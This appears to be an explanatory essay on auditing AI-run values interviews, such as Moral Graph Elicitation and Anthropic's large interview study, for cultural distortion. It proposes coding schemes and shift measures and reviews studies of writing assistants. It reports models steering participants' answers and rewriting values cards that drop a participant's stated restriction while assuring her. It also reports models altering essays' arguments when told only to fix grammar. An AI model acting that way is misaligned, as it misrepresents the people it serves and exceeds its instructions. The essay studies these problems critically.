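# Auditing language-model-mediated values elicitation for cultural distortion

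## How a language model collects and rewrites people's values

In AI research, values elicitation means asking people what matters to them and turning their answers into guidance for how an AI system should behave. Companies that build language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that write text in reply to text) have to decide what a model should do when a user wants advice about an abortion or a disobedient child. Their own staff and paid raters have mostly made these decisions. A few projects have asked the public instead, using a language model to conduct the interviews because interviewing thousands of people by hand is slow and expensive.

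The model asks questions, rewrites the answers in a standard form, judges which answers from different people mean the same thing, and helps to sort or rank the results. A values elicitation pipeline is the whole sequence from a person's answer to a finished data set or document. The source record is the person's own words, in the language they used, stored before any model rewrites them. Everything after the source record is at least partly the model's writing. If the model rewrites a Nigerian's answers less faithfully than a Californian's, the guidance will lean towards the Californian's values, possibly without either of them noticing.

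### What counts as a value

Older training methods collect preferences or principles rather than values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare a model's outputs and a training algorithm pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI relies on a short list of written principles. In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gathered such principles from the public through Pol.is, a website where people post statements and vote on each other's. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that this produces a mix of different kinds of remarks, such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". It is also unclear whether two people who upvote the same remark mean the same thing by it.

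Their alternative is Moral Graph Elicitation, which they developed at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, with funding from OpenAI, where Lowe worked for most of the project. The method starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Suppose you want a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend. It has to be open, and it should allow some intimacy. Only the second criterion concerns something you cherish, which makes it a value.

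Klingefjord and his co-authors ask what a person pays attention to while choosing. They call each such criterion an attentional policy and keep the ones that the person regards as part of living well. A value is a set of these policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card records one value as a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of the policies. "Honesty" can become several cards, because one person who values it may attend to the limits of their evidence, another to phrasings that a listener might misread, and a third to a bodily sense of openness or constriction while speaking.

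The card format improves on one-word values because a reader can tell from a card roughly what its holder would do. It also assumes that a value consists of what an individual notices and finds meaningful when making a choice. Every participant's answer has to fit that definition, including answers about obedience, duty or what the neighbours will think.

### The interview and the card

A participant first picks a scenario, a question that a user might ask ChatGPT. The researchers supplied three for their trial. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old son behave properly when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks for a description of the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6th, 2021. The participant then tells a chatbot running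 on OpenAI's GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

From here on the model composes every question. Its instructions give it several ways to get from an opinion to an attentional policy. It can ask what the person attends to in similar choices. If the person offers a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If that doesn't work, it can ask for a story from the person's own life or about somebody they admire. In a footnote to *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) concede that some rules have no underlying value, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. If the rule itself is the participant's considered view, the chatbot has in effect replaced that view with something else.

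Once the chatbot has a list of policies, it checks that they matter to the participant for their own sake. A separate prompt then turns them into a card. The participant sees the chat and the card, and can ask for changes.

Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full, and it shows how much of the wording comes from the model. The participant first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. Asked about her own life, she said she had once thought she was pregnant, would have had an abortion at the time, and had since changed her mind as her faith matured. The chatbot began most of its turns by restating her last answer in its own vocabulary. For example, it described her change of mind as a "process of maturation and reflection". The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", would have ChatGPT help users keep to their religious beliefs.

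She accepted this for Christians only, writing that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users, which seems inconsistent with the purpose of the exercise. She objected again and got much the same answer. Her last reply was "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The card does not include this restriction, and the transcript contains no revision. In the finished graph, the winning value in that card's branch was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses the individual's personal relationship with their faith and their own conscience. Many readers will prefer that value to what she wrote, but it is very different, even though she and the model shared a language and, broadly, a culture.

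### Merging the duplicates

A graph with one card per participant would be unusable, so the pipeline merges cards that seem to express the same value. According to the paper's appendix, it does this before the participant sees the card. After the model drafts a custom card, software converts the card's attentional policies (but not its title or summary) into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software then searches the accepted cards for near neighbours and prompts the model to judge whether any of them expresses the same value.

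The prompt sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

- People following either list of policies would pay attention to exactly the same things.
- Someone who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The two cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- Both authors would put any remaining difference down to an oversight, and would agree to correct it.

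These conditions are strict, and for the second and fourth the model must predict, without asking anyone, how particular people would react. If it finds a match, the participant sees the older card, drafted from somebody else's interview, and answers a question about how well it represents what they care about. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool.

### Stories, votes and ranking

The cards do not show which value should take priority when two conflict, so the pipeline also collects judgements about which value is wiser. One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there, because the first makes clear what was important about the second or balances it against other concerns.

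The model prepares these comparisons almost entirely by itself. It reduces each scenario to context labels, short phrases such as "When advising someone in distress". It groups cards that could plausibly be less wise and wiser versions of each other. It then writes a transition story for a pair of cards, about a person who used to live by the first value and now lives by the second. To write the story, it first names something that both values are "really about", then states what the person has understood about the first value, and then revises the old attentional policies one at a time to suit the new value.

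In one pair from the trial's parenting scenario, the first card was "Inspiring Discipline" and the second was "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4's output described both as being about achievement and personal growth, and said that curiosity could be the more powerful driver. In the finished story, the narrator forces themselves through routines and feels exhausted, then talks to a friend about astronomy and ends up reading about it for hours. Participants saw the story and both cards, but not the stages that produced the story.

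Each participant reads three stories, chosen because they lie close to the participant's own value in the embedding space, and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person in each story became wiser. When most voters agree, the software draws an edge, an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one for that context. Edelman and Klingefjord discard an edge if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers are spread too widely across the possible responses.

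The result is a moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues write it as a set of five things, G = (S, C, U, V, E): scenarios, contexts, users, values and edges. The elicitation process is a function

MGE: (S, U) → (C, V, E)

which takes in scenarios and people and gives back contexts, cards and edges. The language model has no symbol of its own in this notation, although it writes every context, drafts every card and tells the story behind every edge.

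The last step ranks the cards with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to order web pages. A card scores higher if many arrows lead to it, and higher still if those arrows come from high-scoring cards. So if one participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, the first vote also helps D, a card the first participant may never have seen. The team compares this to hiring by referral, where you ask everyone for the best person they know and then follow the chain. Errors spread the same way, so a story that misrepresents one card can shift the scores of cards several steps away.

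To train a model on the graph, developers would work out which context a conversation falls under, look up that context's highest-ranked card, and have people or another model rate replies by how well they follow the card's policies.

### The American trial and what came after it

The team ran the process on 500 people recruited through Prolific, an online panel, to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Edelman and Klingefjord first reported the results in October 2023, when they called the method Democratic Fine-Tuning, and the 2024 paper gives a fuller account. The process produced a values card for 97% of participants. The final graph had 85 values and 100 edges, with one small cycle, a loop of arrows that leads back to its starting point. In the survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, though this figure needs careful interpretation.

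Those counts imply a lot of merging. If each of the roughly 485 people who reached a card contributed one, then about 400 of them appear in the graph under a card that the model drafted from someone else's interview. That may be harmless among Americans answering the same three questions, but it makes the matching prompt one of the most consequential pieces of text in the pipeline.

The team used a prompt to find 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them, or about 13. In the paper's most striking result, this card rose to the top of the PageRank ordering as votes came in, while its position by direct votes slipped a little. The team interprets this as a sign that the graph identifies expertise without anyone having to name the experts beforehand.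 That may be right, but the evidence comes from a small number of conversations on one topic in one country.

The team used an American sample because of cost, and the paper says it "remains to be seen" how well the process works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 the team had hoped to expand quickly from three scenarios to 100, with participants from around the world, and estimated that recruiting them and running the model would cost $50,000.

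That run does not seem to have happened. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal, Klingefjord described the next step as generating synthetic data (examples that a model writes) and training an open model on it, with crowd workers judging the result. An undated project list from the Meaning Alignment Institute shows a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" in progress, and it places a moral graph on San Francisco housing policy and talks about peacebuilding among the projects that still need funding. The institute's newsletter lists posts up to February 2026, and none of their titles suggests a second round with participants, in the United States or elsewhere.

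They have since moved to broader questions. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), want to align institutions as well as AI systems, using what they call thick models of value. Klingefjord argues in *Model Integrity and Character*, a February 2026 post, that AI companies should write down a model's values in a structured format that people can compare and revise. The values card is one such format, but as far as the published record shows, only Americans have tested it.

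### Anthropic's interviews

Anthropic has worked on a much larger scale, with a different design. It first built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct research interviews, and tested it on 1,250 professionals in conversations of 10 to 15 minutes (Anthropic, 2025). The tool drafts an interview plan from the research goals, and human researchers edit the plan before the interviews start. Afterwards, a researcher and the tool analyse the transcripts together, and a separate AI program groups them by theme. For that test, the researchers also put their own hypotheses about each group of participants into the interviewer's instructions, which would worry most survey methodologists. However, Anthropic released the transcripts with the participants' consent, so outsiders can compare its conclusions with what people typed.

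The large study followed in December 2025, when Anthropic spent one week inviting everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview. In total, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a fixed list of questions with follow-ups that the interviewer adapted to each answer. One question was what AI would do for you if you could wave a magic wand, and another was how AI might develop in ways contrary to your vision or what you value.

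For this study, Anthropic built classifiers rather than using cards, stories or votes. Each classifier is a prompt that has Claude read an interview and assign it to categories. Claude gave each person's hopes one main category out of nine, such as "professional excellence" (18.8% of people), "life management" (13.5%) or "learning & growth" (8.4%). For worries, one interview could fall into several categories. Claude also picked out representative quotations, which people then checked for identifying details.

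Respondents to this study saw the interviewer's questions and their own answers. In its main write-up, Anthropic does not mention showing people the category Claude gave them or letting them dispute it. Anthropic also does not explain there whether the classifiers read the interviews in the original languages or in translation, or how often they agreed with a human reader. It refers readers to an appendix for the details of its methods.

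The interviewer's follow-up questions also deliberately shaped the answers. Many people first talked about productivity, then gave a different answer when the interviewer asked what the productivity was for. A wish to automate email became a wish for time with family. Anthropic presents this as finding what people really want, and that may well be right. The Moral Graph chatbot similarly looks for the good thing behind a rule, and both methods rely on the assumption that the second answer is truer than the first.

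A single category can also hide the reason behind a wish. Respondents in East Asia were the most likely in the world to be placed in "financial independence", at 15%. Anthropic defines this category as financial freedom or economic security, and its examples include "escaping economic constraints". When the researchers read quotations from these respondents, they found that many tied money to family obligation and filial piety. One Korean respondent wanted to provide for their parents' retirement. A table of percentages would not have shown these motives.

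People who had no part in assigning these categories may later use them. Anthropic has already used the interviews a second time, in *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which compares productivity gains and fears of losing work across occupations.

### A constructed example

The following case is invented, and comes from neither project's data. Suppose that somebody runs Moral Graph Elicitation in India, with interviews in Hindi and cards in English. A mother picks the parenting scenario, thinks of her own son, and types:

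> मेरा बेटा होमवर्क नहीं करता, इससे घर की इज़्ज़त घटती है। मैं उसके दादाजी से कहूँगी कि वे उससे बात करें।

The source record is two sentences, which translate roughly as "My son doesn't do his homework, and this lowers the family's *izzat*. I would ask his grandfather to speak to him." *Izzat* is something like honour or standing, the regard others have for a person or, here, a household. The word for grandfather, *dada*, means the father's father; Hindi has a different word for the mother's father.

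After a few friendly questions about what she hopes for her son, the model writes this card:

> **Nurturing self-motivation**
>
> ChatGPT should help the parent nurture the child's own motivation to learn.
>
> - SIGNS of what the child is curious about
> - OPPORTUNITIES for the child to take responsibility for his work
> - CONVERSATIONS with a trusted person who can encourage the child

The card gives sensible advice, and the mother might well agree with every line. It roughly keeps the part about homework, but it replaces the grandfather with "a trusted person", who could as easily be a teacher or a friend, and who encourages where the grandfather might have admonished. It also omits the family's *izzat*, and with it the idea that the boy's homework concerns anyone besides him.

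Later steps could move her card further from what she typed. If the pool already held "Igniting Curiosity", the matching prompt might classify her card as the same value, and she would then see that card instead of her own. If she had instead told Anthropic's interviewer that she wanted AI to help with her son's homework for the sake of the family's *izzat*, a classifier would have had to assign her answer to one of nine categories. "Learning & growth" seems the most likely, and none of the nine mentions a family's standing.

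## What counts as cultural distortion

Cultural distortion is a change of meaning by the pipeline that either affects cultural groups unequally or pulls them towards one group's outlook. It has to be a pattern across people. When the model dropped *izzat* from the Hindi-speaking mother's card, it distorted what she meant, but one card can't show whether the model does this more to Indians than to Americans. The bias can be unintentional, and the pull can be towards a non-Western outlook.

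A random error, such as a reason credited to the wrong speaker, has no consistent direction and is about equally common in every group. Unrepresentative sampling happens before the interview starts. If a project recruits only Indians who are comfortable writing English, its data will misrepresent India even if every card is accurate. You find a sampling problem by comparing the participants with the population, and a distortion by comparing what each participant said with what the model wrote.

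Loss of personal style is harder to separate from cultural distortion. Leaving somebody's jokes off a card makes them sound duller, but a reader would still expect them to make the same choices. If a card leaves out the apologies in a Japanese employee's account of refusing a boss, it may also lose the employee's sense of what a junior person owes a senior one. A reasonable test is whether someone who read only the card would expect the person to act differently than the full account suggests.

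An output can also differ from a first answer because the participant really changed her mind. She might start with "boys need discipline" and type, a few questions later, that she is mostly worried about her son being lonely. The source record contains this change because she wrote it herself. Similarly, the model might help clarify her view by suggesting a wording, which she then adopts and explains why she prefers it to her own. If she only clicks "yes", it is much less clear whether the wording clarified her view, since people approve wordings for many reasons.

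### Seven kinds

The pipeline can distort a meaning in at least seven ways. The examples here are invented.

- Omission: a trader in Accra gives three reasons for lending money to a cousin, and the card leaves out their grandmother's wishes.
- Replacement of a concept by a near equivalent: the Chinese *xiao*, what a child owes their parents, becomes "love of family".
- Recasting a duty to others as a personal choice: "I have to look after my mother" becomes "I find meaning in caring for my mother".
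- Softening of a stance: "Charging interest is wrong" becomes "I am careful about charging interest".
- Merging of distinct values: a Quaker who sits in silence to listen for God shares a card with an office worker who does it to calm down.
- Steering by questions: a widow has been talking about her sons, the chatbot asks what she wants for herself, and she starts talking about travel.
- Exclusion of values that do not fit the card format: "We fast because God commands it" produces no card, because it names nothing that the speaker weighs up when choosing.

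A model could do any of these to everyone equally, which would be bad but not cultural. But there is reason to expect at least some of them to affect some cultures more than others. Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990), in *Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States*, asked 400 Indian and American adults and children about hypothetical people who failed to help somebody in need. The Indians tended to treat the failure as a moral matter in every condition, including minor needs and strangers. The Americans tended to do so only when a life was at stake, or when a parent neglected a child's moderately serious need. So when the need is minor, changing "I must help" to "I choose to help" would alter the views of many Indians much more than those of many Americans. The study is more than three decades old, and the difference may have narrowed since.

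The evidence on softening is newer but comes from one culture. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 native English speakers in the US write about whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among participants who relied heavily on a language model than among those who wrote alone. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have used it more.

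Their second experiment avoids this problem. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and asked three models to edit them. Even when told to fix only the grammar, the models sometimes altered the argument. One student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, and a model changed this to not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The students' own revisions changed the essays much less, and in more varied directions.

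The design of the values card causes some of the exclusion. Klingefjord and colleagues sort possible guiding principles for the abortion question into types, and they class "Follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule. In the same row, under values, they list criteria such as whether the model can help the person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience. Participants supplied these criteria, but the criteria don't replace the rule. Someone who thinks a priest should answer the question wouldn't be satisfied with advice from a sensible aunt, even though she meets the criterion of wisdom and experience.

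### Measuring the shift

To find a pattern across people, an auditor needs something to count. Take a feature v that a coder can score in both texts, such as the share of a person's reasons that cite duties to others. Call the source record x and the output (a card, a category or a summary) y. Then, for each person,

shift = v(y) − v(x)

Average the shifts within each group. The distortion is cultural when the mean shifts differ between groups, or when the gap between the groups shrinks. Suppose the scores come out like this:

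| | Source record | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Gap between them | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.23 |

In their own words, people in group A cited duties to others twice as often as people in group B. Anyone who read only the model's outputs would think the groups were fairly similar.

The gap changes by the difference between the two mean shifts (here, −0.25 minus −0.02), so a shrinking gap implies unequal shifts. But unequal shifts can also widen the gap. This would happen if the model stereotyped group A by putting family duty into every card, whether or not the person had mentioned it, which would also be cultural distortion.

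Random error can also shrink a gap. If the model flipped one reason in five at random, from duty to something else or the other way round, group A would fall from 0.70 to 0.62 and group B would rise from 0.35 to 0.41. The gap would shrink to 0.21, although the errors favoured neither group. In the table, by contrast, group B hardly moves while group A moves most of the way towards it, so both shifts are worth reporting as well as the gap.

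A model can produce unequal shifts while applying the same rule to everybody. If it recast half of all duties as personal choices, group A would lose 0.35 and group B only 0.175, because A started with twice as many duties. This should still count as cultural distortion, because group A's values are altered more whether or not the model could tell who was speaking.

The measure misses some distortion. It can't detect when a question steered a participant, because the steered answer is already part of x. A participant whose value never became a card has no y and drops out of the average, so an audit should also report how many people in each group had no output. With only two groups, an equal shift in both looks harmless even if it moves both towards a third, as when Indian and Nigerian answers shift equally far towards American ones.

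### Evidence from writing assistants

The nearest evidence comes from experiments on AI writing tools. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had only ever lived in one country. The two groups differed on eight of ten values in a short questionnaire. Everyone wrote four texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write alone, and 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept or ignore as they typed.

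The Indians relied more on the suggestions. On average, the model supplied 53% of the characters in their finished texts, compared with 42% for the Americans. To see whether the texts converged, the researchers turned each one into an embedding and computed the cosine similarity between pairs, a score that is higher when two texts are more alike. The average similarity between an Indian text and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

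Cosine similarity doesn't show which group's writing changed, so the researchers also compared each country's assisted texts with the other country's unassisted ones. Assistance brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

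This measure can also track the length of texts instead of their content, as Liu and Shu (2026) showed with millions of Reddit comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. This probably doesn't matter much here, because the essays were of similar length and Liu and Shu did not rate any study that used this kind of embedding and a single-period design as at risk. It would matter more when comparing a long interview with a short card.

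In a second test, which is easier to interpret, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unassisted texts to 83.5% on assisted ones. On the emails alone, which mention few festivals or dishes, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 36 of the 65 people with assistance were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55%, so the classifier could barely tell the two groups' assisted emails apart. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

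Some of the changes were in content. One Indian participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali, while another who had suggestions described new clothes, gifts and "joyous celebrations". The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas barely rose, from 12.5% without suggestions to 13.9% with them. The share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% (13 of 24) to 44% (16 of 36), a difference that could easily be chance.

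Because different people wrote with and without help, the experiment can't show what any assisted participant would have written alone. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) came closer to the shift measure in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* by collecting a baseline from each person. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one alone, one with a direct AI draft, and one with an indirect and apologetic AI draft. They counted markers such as apologies and polite request forms per 100 words.

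With the direct draft, the Japanese writers' scores fell by 3.70 and the Americans' by 0.53. With the apologetic draft, the Americans' scores rose by 4.90 and the Japanese writers' by 0.23. The AI can therefore shift either group's scores, depending on which style of draft it supplies.

These numbers don't estimate what ordinary assistants do. The researchers deliberately picked drafts that contrasted strongly, and participants kept more than 85% of the wording on average, so the people who started furthest from a draft were bound to move most. The analysis also covers only people who asked for a draft both times, which 97% of the Japanese participants and 64% of the Americans did.

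Values interviews resemble these experiments in that a model generates fluent wording and a person decides whether to keep it. A finished card is closer to Sakai and colleagues' full drafts than to a ten-word suggestion. But an interview participant has already typed her own answers before the card appears, so she and an auditor can compare the card with them. The questions that led to those answers also came from the model, however, and a favourite food isn't the kind of value a card is meant to record. The experiments are decent evidence that people accept wording that departs from their group's habits, but weak evidence about how far values cards depart from those habits.

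### A community that disagrees

Comparing groups by their averages can lead people to assume that each group has one set of values. In *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, Jensen interviewed 80 adults in India and the United States whom she expected to lean orthodox or progressive. In both countries, the progressive participants reasoned more in terms of autonomy (roughly, individual rights and choices), and the orthodox ones more in terms of divinity (a sacred order that people should respect).

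Suppose half of an Indian sample scores 0.9 on duties to others and half scores 0.5, and the model writes everyone a card that scores 0.7. The mean shift is zero, but the cards no longer show the community's disagreement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models' summaries of public deliberations tend to under-represent minority stances, which gives some reason to worry about this. The definition can handle the problem if auditors treat orthodox and progressive Indians as separate cultural groups and report the spread of scores as well as the mean.

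The opposite mistake is to expect people to hold the values typical of their culture. If an Indian woman says that she doesn't care about her family's *izzat* and wants her daughter to choose her own career, a card about personal freedom is accurate, even if it sounds Western. Auditors have to compare the card with what she said, not with what Indians supposedly believe.

### A participant who prefers the model's version

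Suppose the Hindi-speaking mother reads "Nurturing self-motivation" and says it is better than what she wrote. It may express what she had been trying to say, which is a clarification, or it may have persuaded her, which is a change of mind. Or she might just like how it sounds. Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users of the model were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone, though they rated their essays as being much less in their own voice. So preferring the model's version doesn't show that it is faithful.

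Persuasion is harder to classify. If the mother has really changed her mind, her card represents her correctly. But if the interviews persuaded 30% of Indians to adopt a more individualist value and changed hardly any Americans' values, the data set would lean towards the American outlook without misrepresenting anyone. It seems right to investigate that pattern as possible steering while leaving her card unchanged.

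### What an output should be faithful to

People who disagree about this case may be using different standards of fidelity. One standard is fidelity to the participant's words. Anyone can check this without guessing what someone in another country meant, and it leaves less room for the model to add moral judgements. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) tested ways of making language models preserve the moral framing of news articles in summaries. Its expert evaluators stressed that keeping quoted text is important and that adding or altering moral framing is risky.

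But words are sometimes a poor guide to what a person means. *Izzat* has no exact English equivalent, so a card in English must either keep a word that most readers don't know or use a translation that loses some of its meaning. People also leave out what seems obvious to them. The mother doesn't explain why the boy's grandfather should be the one to speak to him, probably because nobody she knows would ask.

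The second standard, the meaning she intended, allows for this. People normally want a listener or translator to understand what they meant, and they can correct a misreading. A father who writes that he would kill his son for skipping school doesn't want a card about violence. But nobody else can observe an intention, so a reviewer has to infer it from the words and from knowledge of how people in that community talk. A model is likely to be least accurate at this for the communities it has the least information about.

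Klingefjord and colleagues favour a third standard, the values a person holds on reflection. First answers are often slogans, and people come to understand what matters to them as they meet new situations. Knowing what a rule is meant to protect also helps in cases its author never imagined. This is a strong argument when the purpose is to guide an AI system that will face many such cases. Stopping at first answers would also be disrespectful to participants, because it would deny them the chance to think.

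The trouble is that the chatbot leads the reflection with a particular idea of what lies deeper. *What, why and how?*, a paper on the cultural psychology of religion, describes Miller and Bersoff's finding that Americans regarded helping as more satisfying when people acted on their own initiative than when they responded to social expectations. Indians regarded helping as equally satisfying, and the motive as equally the person's own, in both cases. So when an Indian participant says that she helped because her family expected it, she may already have named what she cares about. A chatbot that keeps asking for a more personal reason would be steering her.

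For an audit, the most defensible standard is probably what the participant meant, with her own words as the evidence. A new view she reaches on reflection can still count if she states it in her own words and the project stores them in the source record. This rule will miss some people who silently change their minds while reading a card, but an auditor couldn't tell them apart from people who are being polite.

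Sometimes the choice of standard makes no difference. The Christian participant in the American trial stated her restriction to fellow Christians in her own words, clearly meant it, and kept it when she had the chance to reconsider, so a card that omits the restriction fails all three standards.

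## Comparing participants' own words with the model's version

The most direct way to look for a change of meaning is to put a participant's words beside the card and go through both, claim by claim. A claim is the smallest piece of a text that its author could accept or reject on its own. An auditor splits both texts into claims, matches them up, and gives each one a code:

- Kept: the claim appears in both texts with the same meaning.
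- Dropped: the claim appears only in the source record.
- Added: the claim appears only in the card.
- Changed: the card has a counterpart, but its meaning is different.

This comparison requires a complete source record. Klingefjord and colleagues write that anyone can trace a winning value in their graph back to what individual users typed, so their design keeps the necessary material. Their participants could also edit a card until they were satisfied. An auditor should therefore code the model's first draft as well as the final card, to see what the model changed and how much of that the participant corrected.

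### Coding the Hindi example

If the Hindi-speaking mother's two sentences are the whole source record, the coding of her card, "Nurturing self-motivation", might look like this:

| Subject | Her words | The card | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | Her son doesn't do it | He needs opportunities to take responsibility for his work | Kept, loosely |
| What is at stake | The family's *izzat* | Nothing | Dropped |
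| A talk | Someone should speak to him | Conversations | Kept |
| Who should talk to him | His father's father | A trusted person | Changed |
| Purpose of the talk | Nothing | To encourage him | Added |
| Motivation | Nothing | His own motivation to learn | Added |
| Curiosity | Nothing | Signs of what he is curious about | Added |

The model kept two of her four claims, dropped one and changed one. Half of the card's six claims are its own additions.

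These counts make the card look better than it is, because almost any parent might make the two surviving claims. So coders should also record how serious each change is. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of how language models explain their answers in different languages, offers a simple scale for this. Two bilingual annotators for each of four languages, including Hindi, independently checked 50 translations and rated the meaning of each as preserved, slightly shifted or greatly shifted.

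The result also depends on how finely the coders split the text. Coders could count "a trusted person who can encourage the child" as one change or as three. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) describes the same problem in research on how writers revise, where treating every small edit as a separate revision can inflate the total and distort the mix of purposes behind the edits. The simplest protection is to split the source records before anyone has seen the cards, so that a coder can't divide a sentence more finely to find more wrong with the card.

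### Agreement between coders

Two people should code each pair of texts independently. Ideally neither knows which group the participant belongs to, since a coder who expects Indian cards to be distorted will probably find distortions in them. But a record written in Hindi reveals the group, and so does the word *izzat* in an English one. Coders can still work without knowing the audit's hypothesis or whether a person or a model wrote the card.

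The audit should then report how often the coders agreed, and a plain percentage can be very misleading here. Suppose that two coders each mark 5 claims out of 100 as changed, but have only one of those claims in common. They agree on 92 claims (the one they both marked and the 91 that neither did), which sounds excellent. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

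κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.92, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. Kappa is about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is this low because the coders disagree about where the changes are, even though both find them rare.

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), language models were told to polish the wording of claims without changing their meaning. The annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, but not on which claims had changed. Some disagreement like this is legitimate. In the homework row of the table, a second coder could reasonably argue that "take responsibility for his work" is an addition, because the mother treated the homework as the family's concern and the card makes it the boy's. An audit should publish such disagreements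 as well as the code the coders eventually settled on.

### The human baseline

Any paraphrase changes something. A card has room for only a title, a sentence and a short list, so even a careful human writer would leave out most of a conversation. Before blaming the model for a loss, an auditor needs to know how much a person would have lost with the same transcript, card format and instructions.

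Take again group A, whose share of reasons citing duties to others fell by 0.25 between record and card, and group B, whose share fell by 0.02. Suppose human writers produce cards from the same records, and the shares fall by 0.15 and 0.02. Then

excess shift = model's shift − human writers' shift

is −0.10 for group A and zero for group B. The model accounts for 0.10 of group A's loss. The other 0.15 would have happened anyway, probably because the card format has little room for duties. It is still cultural distortion, since the format is part of the pipeline, but a better model wouldn't fix it. An audit should report both numbers.

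The choice of human writers matters a lot, because an American who has never heard of *izzat* might drop it too, and the comparison would then miss the model's omission. At least some of the writers should come from the participant's own community, and several should work on each record, because one person's habits make a poor baseline. The Moral Graph trial offers no human-written cards for comparison.

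### Essays with and without a model

Abdulhai and colleagues come closest to such a baseline in the second of their two experiments. In the first, on money and happiness, they randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini. They classed 28 of those 55 as light users because they said the model had generated less than 40% of their text and their transcripts supported this. Twelve of the 55 did not use the model at all.

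Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the remaining heavy users, about 27 people, than among the 45 who wrote alone. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. People chose how heavily to use the model, so this comparison is not randomised. Comparing all 55 with all 45 would have kept the benefit of randomisation. GPT-4o sorted the essays into for, against and neutral, which adds some error of unknown size. The light users' essays looked much like the unaided ones, so the effect, if real, seems to come from letting the model write rather than from consulting it.

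The researchers recruited only native English speakers in the United States so that differences in language or country would not affect the results. The study is therefore evidence that meaning changes, but it can't show that meaning changes more for one culture than another. The researchers also note in their ethics statement that results may differ elsewhere.

The second experiment used the 86 essays on self-driving cars from 2021. University students had written a draft for or against the technology, received comments from an expert, and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, and asked for five kinds of edit: a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, a completion of the essay from its first paragraph, and an expansion.

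To compare the revisions, the researchers converted every draft into an embedding and projected the embeddings onto two dimensions, so that each revision became an arrow from the old draft to the new one. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were mostly much longer, and for all three models they pointed the same way, into a region that contained none of the students' essays. After reading the essays, the researchers concluded that the models were moving the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

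The models also changed the wording a great deal. The students' revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 measure of how much two texts differ in word frequencies, while Claude Haiku, which made the mildest changes of the three models, averaged 0.48 for general revisions. The models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60% in these revisions, whereas the students usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Cutting pronouns could matter for values because words like "we" and "my" often show who owes something to whom.

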